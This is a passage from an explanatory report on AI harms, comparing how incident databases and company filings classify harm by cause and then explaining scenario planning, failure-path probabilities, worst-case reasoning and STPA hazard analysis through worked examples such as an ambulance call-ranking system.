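- 315 (17%) arose in wider society, such as in labour markets or public information.

The middle group includes both malicious use and excessive trust in AI, so it doesn't distinguish misuse from process failure. The last group is the closest match to harm from systems that work correctly, but only a loose one. For example, one classifier could count the unstable hours at Starbucks as a bad output, while another could count them as an effect on working life.

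Claude also had to label whether each harm came from a use within the system's intended purpose or from misuse, as the AI Act uses those terms. This label can't be used to count harms from systems that worked correctly, because "within purpose" also includes harm from errors and bias. A car that crashes because of a fault gets the same label as a scheduler that causes harm while working correctly.

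### What companies tell investors

Company filings could in principle fill gaps in records that depend on the press. American law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues found that for 67% of system failures, a company involved had disclosed that type of risk, either before the incident or in its next filing. The figure was 2% for social system harms, which include disinformation, mass surveillance, damage to the public's shared sources of information and the concentration of power.

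This is probably because a fatal crash can lead to a recall or a lawsuit, while damage to public debate rarely gives any one person a claim against the company. That explanation is an inference, since Allmendinger and colleagues could see only what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost them.

The size of the gap depends partly on how finely the risks are divided. With 24 types of risk, 98% of social system harms went undisclosed, compared with 33% of system failures. With seven broad categories, the figure for social system harms fell to 58%, because a warning about inaccurate chatbots then also counted as a warning about harm to public information. The figure for system failures stayed at 33%. A gap remains either way, but the finer division gives the low estimate of the share of social system harms that were disclosed, 2%.

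Even the 67% figure is generous, because a sentence as vague as Microsoft's "AI algorithms may be flawed" can count as disclosure. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents in their filings. The filings therefore add little information about particular cases, and they add the least about harm that spreads across society.

### Why the shares differ

The AI Incident Database also publishes its own tallies. Its *MIT* page covers 988 incidents, which software sorted into the same broad categories that Allmendinger and colleagues used. Misuse and system problems are almost equally common in this tally.

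| Count | Incidents | Malicious use | Failure of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann | 200 | Unsettled for 24% | 45% |
| AI Incident Database | 988 | 29% | 26% |
| Li and colleagues | 499, generative AI only | 40% | 24% |
| Allmendinger and colleagues, all | 9,001 | 43% | 13% |
| Allmendinger and colleagues, matched to filings | 1,901 | 8% | 30% |

Between the last two rows, the share of misuse fell from 43% to 8% because the selection of cases changed; every incident kept its label. The researchers needed a company's name to match an incident to a filing. Victims of deepfake scams, for example, seldom know which software the scammer used, and 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse incidents had no named provider or deployer of the AI.

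The matched set also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, Google's parent. Five companies account for 76% of the matched incidents. The finding that 58% of harms arose in the system's own behaviour therefore describes a few large firms rather than AI in general.

The first two rows draw on the same database, and much of the difference between them comes from their definitions. Hoffmann counts biased and false output as AI failure, while the automatic tally puts discrimination (219 incidents) and misinformation (109) in separate categories. Adding both to the tally's 261 system problems gives 589, or 60%. Hoffmann's 45% is between that figure and the share for system problems alone.

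An older tally, on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, shows the same problem with harm from systems that operate correctly. Two people independently classified each of 100 incidents. They judged 72 to be accidents and found only four in which the system had behaved more or less as someone responsible for it expected. But they also attributed 35 incidents to poor robustness, a category that includes changes in the system's surroundings. Some of the 72 accidents probably involved such changes, but the tally doesn't show how many.

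The type of AI matters too. Li and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, in which most harm was unintended and fell on the user. They attribute the difference to generative AI. That is plausible, since deepfakes make it easy to hurt others. But the earlier researchers had language models classify the incidents, so the method may explain some of the difference.

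Agreement with a human coder is a partial measure of how far to trust a language model's classifications. Allmendinger and colleagues compared Claude Opus 5.5 with a human on 100 incidents using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. It is κ = (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the share of cases on which two coders agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 90% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.8.

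Claude and the human agreed very closely across all labels, with a score of 0.92. Two Claude models agreed less closely on where a harm arose, with scores of 0.73 to 0.80, so the 58%, 25% and 17% figures are less certain than the categories of risk. The two models may also make the same mistakes because they come from the same company. Still, classification errors of this size can't explain a drop from 43% to 8%.

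### Harm that never becomes an incident

All these counts are based on events. *AI Incident Database*, a set of slides hosted by NIST, the American standards institute, considers several names for what the database should collect. It rejects "failures" because the word would leave out intended harm, and "hazards" because hazards are "Not event-y". The word "incidents" includes intended harm but excludes harm that has no particular date. The AIAAIC Repository is stricter and requires the event to be sudden.

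Hoffmann gives three examples of harm that rarely occurs as a single event: AI's energy use, the effect on education when students rely on AI too much, and the effect of AI companions on human relationships. In Li and colleagues' 499 incidents, environmental harm appears twice, and job loss, addiction and over-reliance appear once each. These counts are almost no evidence of how common the harms are, because the researchers deliberately avoided treating a single incident as a sign of slow damage. If an image generator copied an artist's work, they recorded the copyright violation but not a gradual loss of income for artists.

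Harm can also consist of many small events that nobody connects. Callers in Chicago could not have known that they waited longer for the police partly because of ShotSpotter.

Even events with a date enter the records only if a journalist writes about them. Hoffmann warns that the AI Incident Database over-represents cases that grab attention or fit a current debate. Li and colleagues expect the records to contain too many deepfakes and too few problems that companies find in their own testing, because companies have little reason to publish those problems. Employees who use AI without permission also hide it. Allmendinger and colleagues add that the records over-represent large companies in the English-speaking world.

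Differences in press coverage can distort each cause's share of recorded incidents. Suppose system failures and correctly working systems each cause harm 1,000 times, and the press reports 10% of the harms from failures but only 1% of the others. The database then holds 100 harms from failures and 10 from correctly working systems, so failures account for 91% of recorded harms but only half of actual ones. Nobody knows the true reporting rates, so the actual shares can't be calculated from the database.

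This bias doesn't always favour system failures, because the records miss failures that are hard to notice as well as hard-to-notice harm from working systems. The coding fault in Arkansas came to light only in a lawsuit, and similar faults elsewhere may never have surfaced.

Single entries can also represent very different amounts of harm. *AI-Powered Cyberattacks Target Autonomous AI Agents and Enterprises* (2025), one entry in the OECD's monitor, contains a machine-written summary of a security company's annual report and covers attacks by criminals and governments over a wide area. Li and colleagues excluded the monitor from their study because software compiles it and its definition of an incident is broader. The monitor supplied 6,129 of the 9,001 incidents in Allmendinger and colleagues' study.

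### Do critics assume too readily that AI works?

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that critics who warn that an AI system will be unfair, opaque or too powerful often wrongly assume that it does what its seller promises. Auditors of hiring software, for example, check whether it selects enough people from protected groups but rarely whether its predictions are valid. Software meant to recognise criminals by their faces would still not work if it were wrong equally often about every group.

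People have to weigh the harm from a working product against its benefits, and they will disagree about the result. A product that doesn't work has few benefits to weigh, so the buyer has a strong case for getting rid of it. Performance is also often easier to measure than fairness, and American consumer protection law already covers misleading claims about products.

Hoffmann, conversely, worries that people who try to prevent harm focus on faults and misuse and overlook systems that do damage while working properly. On this view, better testing would not have helped the baristas at Starbucks.

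The dispute is partly about labels. Raji and colleagues use "failure" for much of what this report puts under other causes. Their categories include systems that can't cope with changed conditions, which can be classed here as context change, police who run unsuitable photographs through facial recognition (careless misuse), and benefits systems without a working appeals process (process failure). They also call the English-test affair a design failure, because nobody built the system to protect innocent people. Hoffmann blames the human reviewers, so either side could count the case as evidence for its view.

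The study began with more than 800 cases from the AIAAIC Repository and kept 283 in which the technology's failure had caused the harm. The resulting catalogue is a useful record of the ways AI breaks down, but it can't show how common failure is because it excludes all the other cases.

Hoffmann's claim is also hard to test with incident records. The database contains few striking cases of harm from working systems. Hoffmann suggests that the press neglects such cases, but the database would look the same if they were rare. Studies like the one in Chicago, which measured what happened to everyone in a district, provide better evidence.

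Part of Raji and colleagues' argument is out of date. Writing a few months before the release of ChatGPT, they thought fears about the misuse of language models rested largely on hype, although they called the threats credible. Malicious use has since become the most common problem in Li and colleagues' incidents. Raji and colleagues' warning about products that don't work has held up better for text, where false information is still a prevalent cause of harm and malicious use mostly involves images, audio and video. They also called fears of losing control of AI extremely premature, because AI often couldn't carry out the tasks people gave it. That reasoning is weaker now that hackers have used an AI agent to break into real organisations.

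The counts rule out two extreme positions: that AI harms people mainly by working too well, and that nearly all harm comes from malfunction. Hoffmann's random sample contains 89 failures, while malicious use makes up 43% of Allmendinger and colleagues' 9,001 incidents and 29% of the AI Incident Database's own tally. The counts don't show which route causes the most harm, because they give an embarrassing chatbot reply the same weight as the cuts in Arkansas. They also can't be used to calculate the risk per use, because they don't include the number of times people used AI without incident.

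Incident records also can't show whether critics give too little attention to failures or to harm from working systems, because that depends on what critics write. As some evidence that failures are neglected, Raji and colleagues cite a review of AI ethics guidelines, few of which acknowledged that AI might not work as advertised. But both complaints can be right, even about the same product. For example, ShotSpotter's accuracy is unproven, and its correct alerts still cause delays.

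Hoffmann wants governments to make incident reporting mandatory, with details about the system involved. This would help distinguish misuse from harm by design and would reveal more of the failures that companies now keep to themselves. It would reveal much less of the harm that builds up slowly, because a company can only report an incident that somebody has noticed.

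## How best-case, worst-case and failure scenarios are built

Incident records contain only harm that has already happened, so finding a harm in advance requires imagining how it could happen. Planners have been developing methods for this since the 1940s.

### From nuclear war to the price of oil

The management magazine strategy+business traces scenario planning to Herman Kahn, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation advising the American military. In the late 1940s he began telling short stories about how hostile countries might use nuclear weapons. The word "scenario" came from film and theatre, where it means a brief plot outline. In *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn (1967) wanted more detail than that, because an analyst who has to say what happens next can't skip the awkward parts. The detail also shows the branching points, where someone's decision changes the course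 of events.

In 1967 two planners from the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, took part in an exercise that Kahn led at the Hudson Institute, according to *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history that draws on Shell's scenario archives. Shell then planned on the assumption that the future would bring more of the same. Wack's colleagues at Shell's French company tried an alternative. They asked whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open up an oil market that favoured national companies. They considered two possible answers to each question, which combined to give four scenarios.

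Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, recalls that this exercise hardly helped anyone make a decision. The scenarios restated uncertainties everybody already knew about and pointed to simplistic, conflicting strategies. He came to think that planners first had to separate what was uncertain from what earlier events had already settled. For example, if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, high water will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares in about a week.

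Shell's planners then looked for the oil market's equivalent of the rain. They studied what each producing country wanted and concluded that none had both large reserves and a use for much more oil money. The countries that could pump more therefore had good reason not to, while demand kept growing. In September 1972 the planners showed Shell's top managers scenarios in which the oil supply was disrupted in 1975, and the actual disruption came in the autumn of 1973.

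This made scenarios famous among managers, but *Ghost in a Shell* treats the fame as partly a myth. It argues that Shell also used scenarios to influence governments and the public, presenting attractive futures for the oil industry while others were talking about limits to natural resources. Wack admits that in the months after the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres acted on them. The episode is fair evidence that careful analysis can reveal a coming change, but it only weakly supports the claim that scenarios alter what a company does. It also gives readers reason to be cautious about scenarios a company writes about its own product.

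Scenario analysis is now a standard technique, described in IEC 31010, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard on assessing risk. IEC (2019) distinguishes short-term scenarios, which follow the consequences of an initial event such as a power cut, from long-term ones, which explore major shifts in technology or society. According to the standard, scenario analysis can't predict how probable those long-term shifts are.

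### Building the scenarios

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) describes the usual procedure. The paper is for companies that want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or outperforms people on a wide variety of mental tasks, but the same steps work for less capable systems.

In an invented example, a city's ambulance service buys an AI system that listens to emergency calls and ranks them by urgency. Dispatchers see the ranked list, can move a call up or down, and send the next free crew to the call at the top.

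The team starts by choosing a few driving forces, the events or trends that would make the most difference. For the ambulance service, these might include the weather, the number of dispatchers on duty, how full the hospitals are, and what callers learn about the system. The list has to be short because the combinations multiply. If each force can go one of two ways, two forces give four scenarios and five give 32. Wack found that describing just four scenarios in as much detail as a normal plan nearly quadrupled his team's work. Koessler and Schuett point out that the method includes no guidance on which forces to choose, so the result depends heavily on who takes part.

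Next, the team combines the forces. A scenario matrix combines the two most important ones. The ambulance service could pair ordinary weather or a heatwave with full or short staffing, which gives four situations. An event tree suits cases where the order of events matters. It starts with one event that either happens or doesn't, and each branch splits again at the next event. For example, the first split could be whether a heatwave comes, the second whether the system misjudges the calls during it, and the third whether the dispatchers notice the errors.

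The team then writes a story for each combination. In a heatwave with too few staff, for example, many elderly people might call on the third hot day because they feel dizzy or confused. The system learned from three years of calls that included no long heatwave, and in those years dizziness was rarely urgent, so it ranks people with heatstroke low on the list. The dispatchers, who have twice the usual number of calls, send crews to the callers at the top and stop reading the rest.

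Finally, the group looks for risks in each story. People with different jobs tend to notice different ones. Khazzam and Tophoff, writing for accountants, imagine executives discussing a hurricane, in which one thinks of blocked transport routes but not of flooding at the company's own buildings. In the ambulance example, a dispatcher would know how long it takes to override the ranking, and a paramedic might point out that crews also fall ill in the heat.

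Microsoft's (2022) guide to assessing the impact of AI systems gives its product teams a list of prompts for this stage. The prompts cover a system's users, the people it is used to judge, bystanders, relatives and anyone who might abuse it. Teams also list every use they can think of, however outlandish, before sorting the uses into intended, unsupported and misuse. In the guide's example, a system predicts how long patients will stay in hospital so that staff can allocate beds. The exercise identifies another use, in which insurers refuse to pay for any stay longer than the prediction.

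Koessler and Schuett add that a company can keep its scenarios and compare them with events, so that it has a warning if the early steps of a bad scenario start to occur. They also note that there is little evidence that scenarios built this way come true. Whether such scenarios help people notice harms is a separate question that needs experiments.

### Reasoning backward from a harm

The procedure so far reasons forward, from conditions to consequences. Other methods begin with the harm and work back to its causes.

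In a fishbone diagram, the harm is the head of the fish, and the bones are broad categories of cause such as equipment, people, surroundings, procedures, management and money. The team keeps asking "why?" about each category until the answers stop being useful. In Koessler and Schuett's example, an aircraft tyre has failed. One cause is mismatched tyres, and a cause of the mismatch is that somebody replaced an old tyre with a newer version.

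For the ambulance service, the head could be "a patient with heatstroke waits too long". On the equipment bone, the patient waited because the system ranked the call low. It did so because its training data contained no long heatwave, and nobody had asked the supplier about the weather in the years the data covered. On the people bone, the dispatcher didn't correct the ranking because she had too many calls, partly because several colleagues were on summer holiday.

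The heatwave causes the problems on both bones, since it misleads the system and overloads the dispatcher at the same time. A fishbone diagram cannot show this well. Koessler and Schuett list this as a general weakness of the method, which follows single chains of causes and leaves out the interactions between them.

A bow tie diagram puts an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Preventive controls go between the causes and the event, and reactive controls go between the event and the consequences. Suppose the event is urgent calls being placed near the bottom of the list. A faulty software update could cause this, and a preventive control would be to test every update on old calls first. One consequence is that a patient gets worse while waiting, and a reactive control would be a nurse who phones back anyone who has waited more than 20 minutes.

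More elaborate bow ties include escalation factors, which are conditions that weaken a control. The heatwave is one, because the nurse can't phone people back while she is busy answering new calls. The simple version would have counted her as a safeguard even on days when she wasn't available. Koessler and Schuett also note that companies need to protect some of these diagrams, which would help an attacker find the weak points.

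Backward reasoning is good at finding further causes of a known harm, but somebody has to name the harm first. A team at Starbucks might have drawn a fishbone diagram for "too few staff at lunchtime" and never thought to draw one for "a barista can't arrange childcare". Forward reasoning can find a harm nobody had in mind, but it can miss a cause that is obvious when reasoning backward. It makes sense to reason forward first and then work back from each harm. Analysts using system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) also reason backward, but they examine how people and machines control a system and don't assume that any part has to break.

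### Best case, worst case and failure path

Khazzam and Tophoff quote a version of the standard that suggests sets of "best case", "worst case" and "expected case" scenarios. Specialists often criticize such sets. *Exploring the Use of Scenarios*, a text on strategic planning, calls best-case, worst-case and status quo scenarios "hardly" what the inventors of the method intended. Wack likewise dismisses scenarios in which oil costs either $20 or $40 a barrel.

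Scenarios that differ only in a number are of little use for finding causes. If ambulances arrive after 6 minutes in the best case, 9 in the expected case and 15 in the worst, the service still doesn't know why the times differ. Best-case, worst-case and failure scenarios are more useful when each one answers a different question.

To build **the best case**, analysts assume that the system succeeds completely, then ask who still loses and what comes to depend on it. A ranking system doesn't add any ambulances, so it can only move waiting time from some callers to others. Suppose crews are busy 90% of the time, two thirds of calls are urgent, and urgent and non-urgent calls take equally long on average. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue with priorities, if the average wait is 20 minutes without a ranking, a perfect ranking cuts it to 5 minutes for urgent calls and raises it to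 50 for the others, leaving the overall average at 20. That is probably a good trade, but an old man who has fallen and can't get up would wait longer, and no test of the system's accuracy would reveal this.

People also come to depend on a system that works well. After five good years, the dispatchers who could rank calls by ear may have left, and a one-hour breakdown would do much more damage than in the first week. Teams can easily overlook such effects. Most of Microsoft's prompts about harm start from a shortcoming, such as poor data, unreliable predictions or too little human oversight, although a few ask about the system's effects more generally.

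Shell's planners also used a best case to show how much had to go right. One of their 1972 scenarios, in which oil stayed plentiful, required three extremely unlikely things. Companies had to find very large reserves in every oil region. Producing countries had to pump as much as their customers wanted, even as inflation eroded their earnings. And there could be no wars, accidents or unexpected surges in demand, because there would be no spare capacity. Many of Shell's managers had been assuming something like this future without listing its conditions, and Wack thinks seeing them listed got the managers' attention.

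**The worst case** describes how bad the outcome could be, before anyone estimates its probability. It helps to ask how many people the harm could reach, how long it could last before anyone noticed, and whether anyone could undo it. If 20 cities buy the same ranking software, a faulty update could affect all of them at once. Microsoft suggests thinking like a hacker or imagining what a very negative news story about the system would contain.

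A team can always make a worst case worse by adding another disaster, so it needs a place to stop. Kahn tested whether a scenario was plausible, but he warned against keeping only the most conventional or probable events, since history is full of sequences of events that nobody would have believed beforehand.

**The failure path** sets out the steps that lead to the harm and where somebody could stop each one, so that people can act on the worst case. For example, a manager who learns that "the supplier has never tested the system on calls from a heatwave" can arrange that test, but "hundreds die in a heatwave" doesn't show what to change.

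The table applies the three questions to each route to harm. Its last two rows are the two forms of the fourth route.

| Route | Best case | Worst case | Failure path and a place to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | The ranking is almost never wrong, so dispatchers lose the skill of ranking calls themselves | An update puts cardiac arrests at the bottom of the list in every city that uses the software | Faulty update, no trial, wrong ranking. Run last month's calls through each update first |
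| Process failure | Dispatchers check every call carefully, and each check delays the next caller | Nobody questions a faulty list for several days | Too many warnings, staff dismiss them unread, a real one slips by. Cut the number of warnings |
| Misuse | Callers describe their symptoms honestly, and people who play down their pain wait longest | Attackers flood the line with fake heart attacks during a real disaster | Callers learn which words bring an ambulance, exaggeration spreads, real cases wait. Compare calls with what crews find |
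| Context change | Calls stay as the designers assumed for years, so the service cuts its backup staff | A long heatwave fills the list with heatstroke cases that the system ranks low | Heatwave, wrong ranking, staff miss it. Test the system on calls from past heatwaves |
| Correct-operation harm | Urgent patients get help sooner and the others wait longer | On busy nights, crews never reach some callers at all | New urgent calls keep overtaking an old one, and the patient gets worse. Raise a call's rank as it waits |

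The best-case column is the hardest to fill in because a team that has just built or bought a system is used to thinking that success means no harm.

### Putting numbers on a failure path

A failure path can also have a probability. For the heatwave path, suppose that:

- the chance of a heatwave in any given week is 0.04, or about two weeks a year;
- if there is a heatwave, the system misjudges the new mix of calls with probability 0.5;
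- if it does, the staff miss the problem with probability 0.3.

The chance that all three happen in a given week is 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.006, or 0.6%. The chance of avoiding this for 52 weeks in a row is 0.994⁵², or about 73%, so a path that looks negligible in any one week has about a 27% chance of occurring at least once in a year.

The 0.3 chance that dispatchers miss the problem may be too low for a heatwave. The service might have measured it in a drill during an ordinary week, when dispatchers had time to read the whole list. In a heatwave they are overloaded, and the chance might be 0.8. The weekly probability then rises to 0.016 and the yearly probability to about 57%.

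The mistake was to use a figure for the staff in general when the path needed a figure for the staff during a heatwave. Multiplying was correct, because the probability of a chain of events is always the product of the probabilities of its steps, as long as each one takes account of everything that has already happened on the path. People easily make this mistake when they count safeguards. They treat a system that errs half the time and a team that misses three errors in ten as two separate layers of protection, even though the same heatwave weakens both.

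Plain multiplication may have been reasonable for Shell's first miracle. The company's exploration staff put the chance of finding enough oil at 30% in each region, but thought finding enough in all of them was very unlikely. For four independent regions, the joint chance would be 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. A new drilling method that worked everywhere would have raised that chance, because success in one region would then have made success in the others more likely.

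The yearly figures rest on another assumption, that the weeks are independent of each other. In reality, hot weeks come in clusters. The system's errors probably do too, since a model that misjudges the calls in one heatwave is likely to misjudge them in the next. Suppose the 0.5 means that there is an even chance that the system gets every heatwave wrong and an even chance that it gets every one right. The yearly figures then fall:

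| Assumption about the system's errors | Staff miss the problem 30% of the time | Staff miss it 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Separate chance in each heatwave week | 27% | 57% |
| Wrong in every heatwave or in none | 23% | 41% |

So a link between the steps of a path raised the risk, while a link between the weeks lowered the chance of at least one bad week. Both rows have the same average number of bad weeks. In the second row, those weeks are concentrated in the cities that happened to buy a flawed system, where the same failure will recur until somebody fixes the system.

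All these inputs are guesses, so the totals are too, and the calculation is more useful for comparing remedies. Starting from the 57% case, extra dispatchers during heat warnings might halve the chance that staff miss the problem, from 0.8 to 0.4, lowering the yearly risk to about 34%. Testing and retraining the system on calls from past heatwaves might cut its chance of misjudging them from 0.5 to 0.1, lowering the risk to about 15%. The second remedy looks better even if the heatwave estimate is somewhat off, because an error there would move both results in the same direction.

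Teams can also use more formal methods to get the inputs. In the Delphi technique, experts give estimates separately, read each other's anonymous reasons and then revise their answers. In cross-impact analysis, experts estimate how likely each event is by itself and how likely it is given each of the other events. Software then checks whether the estimates are consistent and generates scenarios from them. For the ambulance service, experts would estimate how a heatwave changes the odds that staff miss an error. Koessler and Schuett found no studies of how accurate the method is. They also warn that it can take months, and that its simulations concentrate on the most likely scenarios and may neglect extreme ones.

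### Whether to plan for the worst

After a team describes a terrible but unlikely scenario, it has to decide how much attention the scenario should get. Some planners prepare for the worst that could happen, while others weight each outcome by its probability.

Critics of worst-case planning usually complain that it has no end. A London Review of Books review of *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), by the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, discusses the One Per Cent Doctrine, the idea that the American government should treat a 1% chance of a catastrophic terrorist attack as a certainty. The reviewer compares the security services that followed this doctrine to a man who sees threats everywhere and cannot rank them. The book describes two opposite mistakes, panic and complete neglect.

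In *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein also makes a more basic objection to universal precaution. Every choice, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a rule against taking any risk of serious harm forbids everything. If the ambulance service refused the ranking system because it might fail in a heatwave, a caller in cardiac arrest could still die waiting behind someone with a sprained ankle.

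This objection works against a rule that forbids all serious risks, but worst-case planners can instead compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the least bad. That rule does give an answer, but it ignores probability. It would reject a system that saves 50 lives every year if there were a one-in-a-billion chance of an outcome slightly worse than anything that could happen without it.

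Defenders of worst-case thinking reply that the probabilities are often unknown. Nobody knows how often a new kind of AI system will fail, and the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) acknowledges that there is little historical data. A made-up probability can do more damage than none if it makes a disaster look negligible. Kahn had a related answer for critics who thought only a paranoid person could invent such grim scenarios. He said that planners have a responsibility to consider the many ways things can go wrong, and that critics can't be certain a scenario is unrealistic when the future is unknown.

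In theory, weighing scenarios by probability doesn't neglect disasters, because a large enough loss counts heavily even when it is unlikely. Sunstein agrees that it makes sense to spend money to prevent a small chance of complete disaster. But common scoring systems don't give the largest losses enough weight. Under the UK toolkit, teams list as many scenarios as possible, however unlikely, then score each from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact and multiply the two. A rare catastrophe scores 1 × 5 = 5, which ranks it below a minor problem that might well happen, which can score 3 × 2 = 6. Because the impact scale stops at 5, a catastrophe counts as only five times as bad as something negligible, when it could be thousands of times as bad.

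The toolkit's likelihood scale also doesn't specify a period. A score of 1 means a probability below 5%, and a score of 3 means 20% to 50%, so the heatwave path would score 1 over a week (0.6%) and 3 over a year (27%). Teams that use such a scale should choose a period before scoring and review the most severe scenarios separately, whatever their total score.

Instead of estimating a tiny probability, analysts can often ask how high it would have to be to change the decision. Suppose an ambulance service can afford either extra summer staff, who would save one life a year on average, or a backup system that would prevent a failure that kills 200 people. The backup saves more lives on average if the chance of that failure is above 1 in 200 a year. Experts who disagree about whether the chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 can still agree that the staff are the better choice. If their estimates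 range from 1 in 50 to 1 in 5,000, the decision depends on which estimate is right, and further research may be worthwhile.

Shell's planners also considered the consequences of being wrong. In 1973, when they were convinced that an oil disruption was coming, they wrote two "phantom" scenarios in which it arrived 5 or 15 years late. They used these scenarios, which they didn't believe, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early. If the ambulance service hires extra dispatchers and the summer is cool, it loses a few months' wages, but if it doesn't hire them and the summer is hot, several people could die.

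Both sides have a point, and whether a precaution needs a probability estimate depends partly on its price. The ambulance service doesn't need one to justify keeping an up-to-date paper copy of its old ranking rules, because the copy costs almost nothing and would help in nearly every bad scenario. A second call centre would cost millions that could otherwise pay for ambulances, so the service needs at least a rough estimate before deciding.

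## Hazard analysis that does not assume a fault

Engineers have long looked for hazards by asking how each part of a machine can break. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they divide a system into parts, list the ways each part can fail, and work out what each failure would do to the rest. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) traces this kind of analysis to military technology in the 1940s and the Apollo missions.

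Suppose a landlord buys an AI system to run the heating in a block of flats for older people. Each flat has a motion sensor. After three hours without movement, the software treats the flat as empty and lets the temperature fall to 12°C. An FMEA might begin like this:

| Part | Possible failure | Effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion sensor | The battery dies, so the software receives no sign of movement | The heating goes down while the tenant is at home | Low-battery warning |
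| Radiator valve | It sticks shut | The flat gets cold | Yearly inspection |
| Software | It crashes | The valves stay as they were | Automatic restart |

These are all worth finding. But a tenant with flu who lies in bed all day also loses her heating, even though the sensor, the valve and the software all work. The sensor correctly detects no movement, so a low-battery warning won't help. An imaginative engineer could add "doesn't notice someone lying still" to the sensor's row, but the method gives engineers little reason to, because the manufacturer only promised that the sensor would detect movement.

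The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes real cases of this kind. The Mars Polar Lander had to fire its engines until its legs touched the ground. Engineers expected the legs to produce false touchdown signals as they unfolded, but the software's requirements didn't mention these signals. The software most likely treated them as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. In Washington state, a rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. The device disabled cars while ferries were carrying them, and the cars blocked the ferries until tow trucks arrived.

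### Accidents as inadequate control

FMEA works well if parts behave the same way together as they do separately. Leveson and Thomas think this was close enough to true for older electrical and mechanical equipment. Software lets engineers build systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can discover by examining each part alone. Event trees have a similar limit because they follow chains of events.

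In the early 2000s Leveson proposed a different account of accidents, which treats safety as a property of the whole system. Safety depends on whether something keeps the system's behaviour within safe limits. If every airline chose its own routes and landing times, the airspace would be dangerous even with faultless aircraft and careful pilots. Air traffic control reduces that danger by keeping aircraft apart. On this view, accidents happen because control is inadequate, and a broken part is only one possible reason for that.

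A controller can be a person, a program or an organisation. It issues commands, which Leveson calls control actions, and receives feedback about their effects. It also needs a picture of the situation, called its process model, and poor feedback makes that picture wrong. Pedals in a flight simulator at the University of Graz kept breaking, though the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. The simulator's software left out the slight dip a real aircraft makes as it comes to a stop, so pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. Leveson and Thomas think the best solution was to add the dip, rather than buy stronger pedals or retrain the pilots.

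### The four steps of STPA

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is the procedure that Leveson and Thomas built on this idea.

The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent. A loss is damage to something that the people involved value, so the list for the heating system could include damage to a tenant's health, her privacy and the landlord's finances. The analysts then look for hazards, which STPA defines as states of the system that lead to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. An occupied flat below 16°C is a hazard because it could kill a frail tenant in a very cold week. The analysts draw the system's boundary around what the designers can influence, so the cold weather falls outside it and does not count as a hazard.

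Next, they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. The landlord sets a target for saving energy. The software sends commands to the valves and receives readings of temperature and movement. A caretaker can override the software, using a screen that shows each flat as "occupied" or "empty". The diagram shows two weaknesses. The tenant cannot turn up her own heating, and the caretaker sees the software's conclusion but not the temperature, so he is likely to repeat its mistake.

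In the third step, the analysts go through every command and ask when it would be unsafe. They check four forms:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The software doesn't turn the heating up when a tenant comes home on a freezing evening |
| Wrongly given | It turns the heating down while a tenant lies still in bed |
| Wrong timing or order | It starts warming the flat only when the tenant arrives, and warming takes three hours |
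| Wrong duration | It keeps up a short energy-saving cut all night |

A complete entry also names the controller, the circumstances and the hazard. The circumstances are essential because turning down the heating is safe in an empty flat.

Finally, the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe command could arise. Perhaps the developers trained the software on data from offices, where people move around, so it learned to classify rooms without movement as empty. The caretaker's screen then shows the sick tenant's flat as empty, so he doesn't knock. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a spacecraft crash in the same way. The legs vibrate, and the computer receives a touchdown signal in mid-air, wrongly concludes that the craft has landed, and disables the thruster.

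The analysts derive a safety requirement from each scenario. For example, the software must never let a flat fall below 16°C unless the tenant has told it that she is away. This protects both the tenant with flu and one whose sensor has a dead battery, without the need for a better sensor.

### Three AI systems

Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on three different systems. Developers in the Netherlands were designing a statistical model to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies before the doctors would suspect it. Researchers in Canada were developing a program that learns to set insulin doses for an artificial pancreas without anyone approving each dose. The third case was text-to-image tools, which some artists use to make storyboards for videos.

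The analysis of the sepsis model relied mainly on a published paper and one meeting with its developers. For the insulin system, the lead author met two researchers monthly for eight months. For the image tools, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people.

In the sepsis case, a baby could die because a doctor misunderstood an alarm and ordered the wrong test, even if the model's accuracy was acceptable. No test of the model alone would reveal this hazard. The model's place in the control structure also depended on hospital policy. An alarm is advice if doctors are free to ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to follow it, the model in effect controls the doctors. American doctors who prescribe under NarxCare are close to this second position.

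The insulin analysis included ordinary faults, such as a pump that releases too little insulin. The analysis of the image tools traced causes further into the companies that make them. Developers could set a safety filter badly because the employee responsible for safety requirements had no time to review the training data before launch. Developers also often used data that a different group had collected earlier, with no feedback between the two groups.

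Rismani and colleagues kept the four steps but adapted their content. They counted harm to artists' creativity and patients' privacy as losses, along with death and injury. They drew boundaries around the processes of building and using a model, because developers choose its data and design but have little control over what it learns. They also allowed a component to be a controller in one setting and a controlled process in another. The four forms of unsafe command needed little change, although whether a command was unsafe often depended on the social setting.

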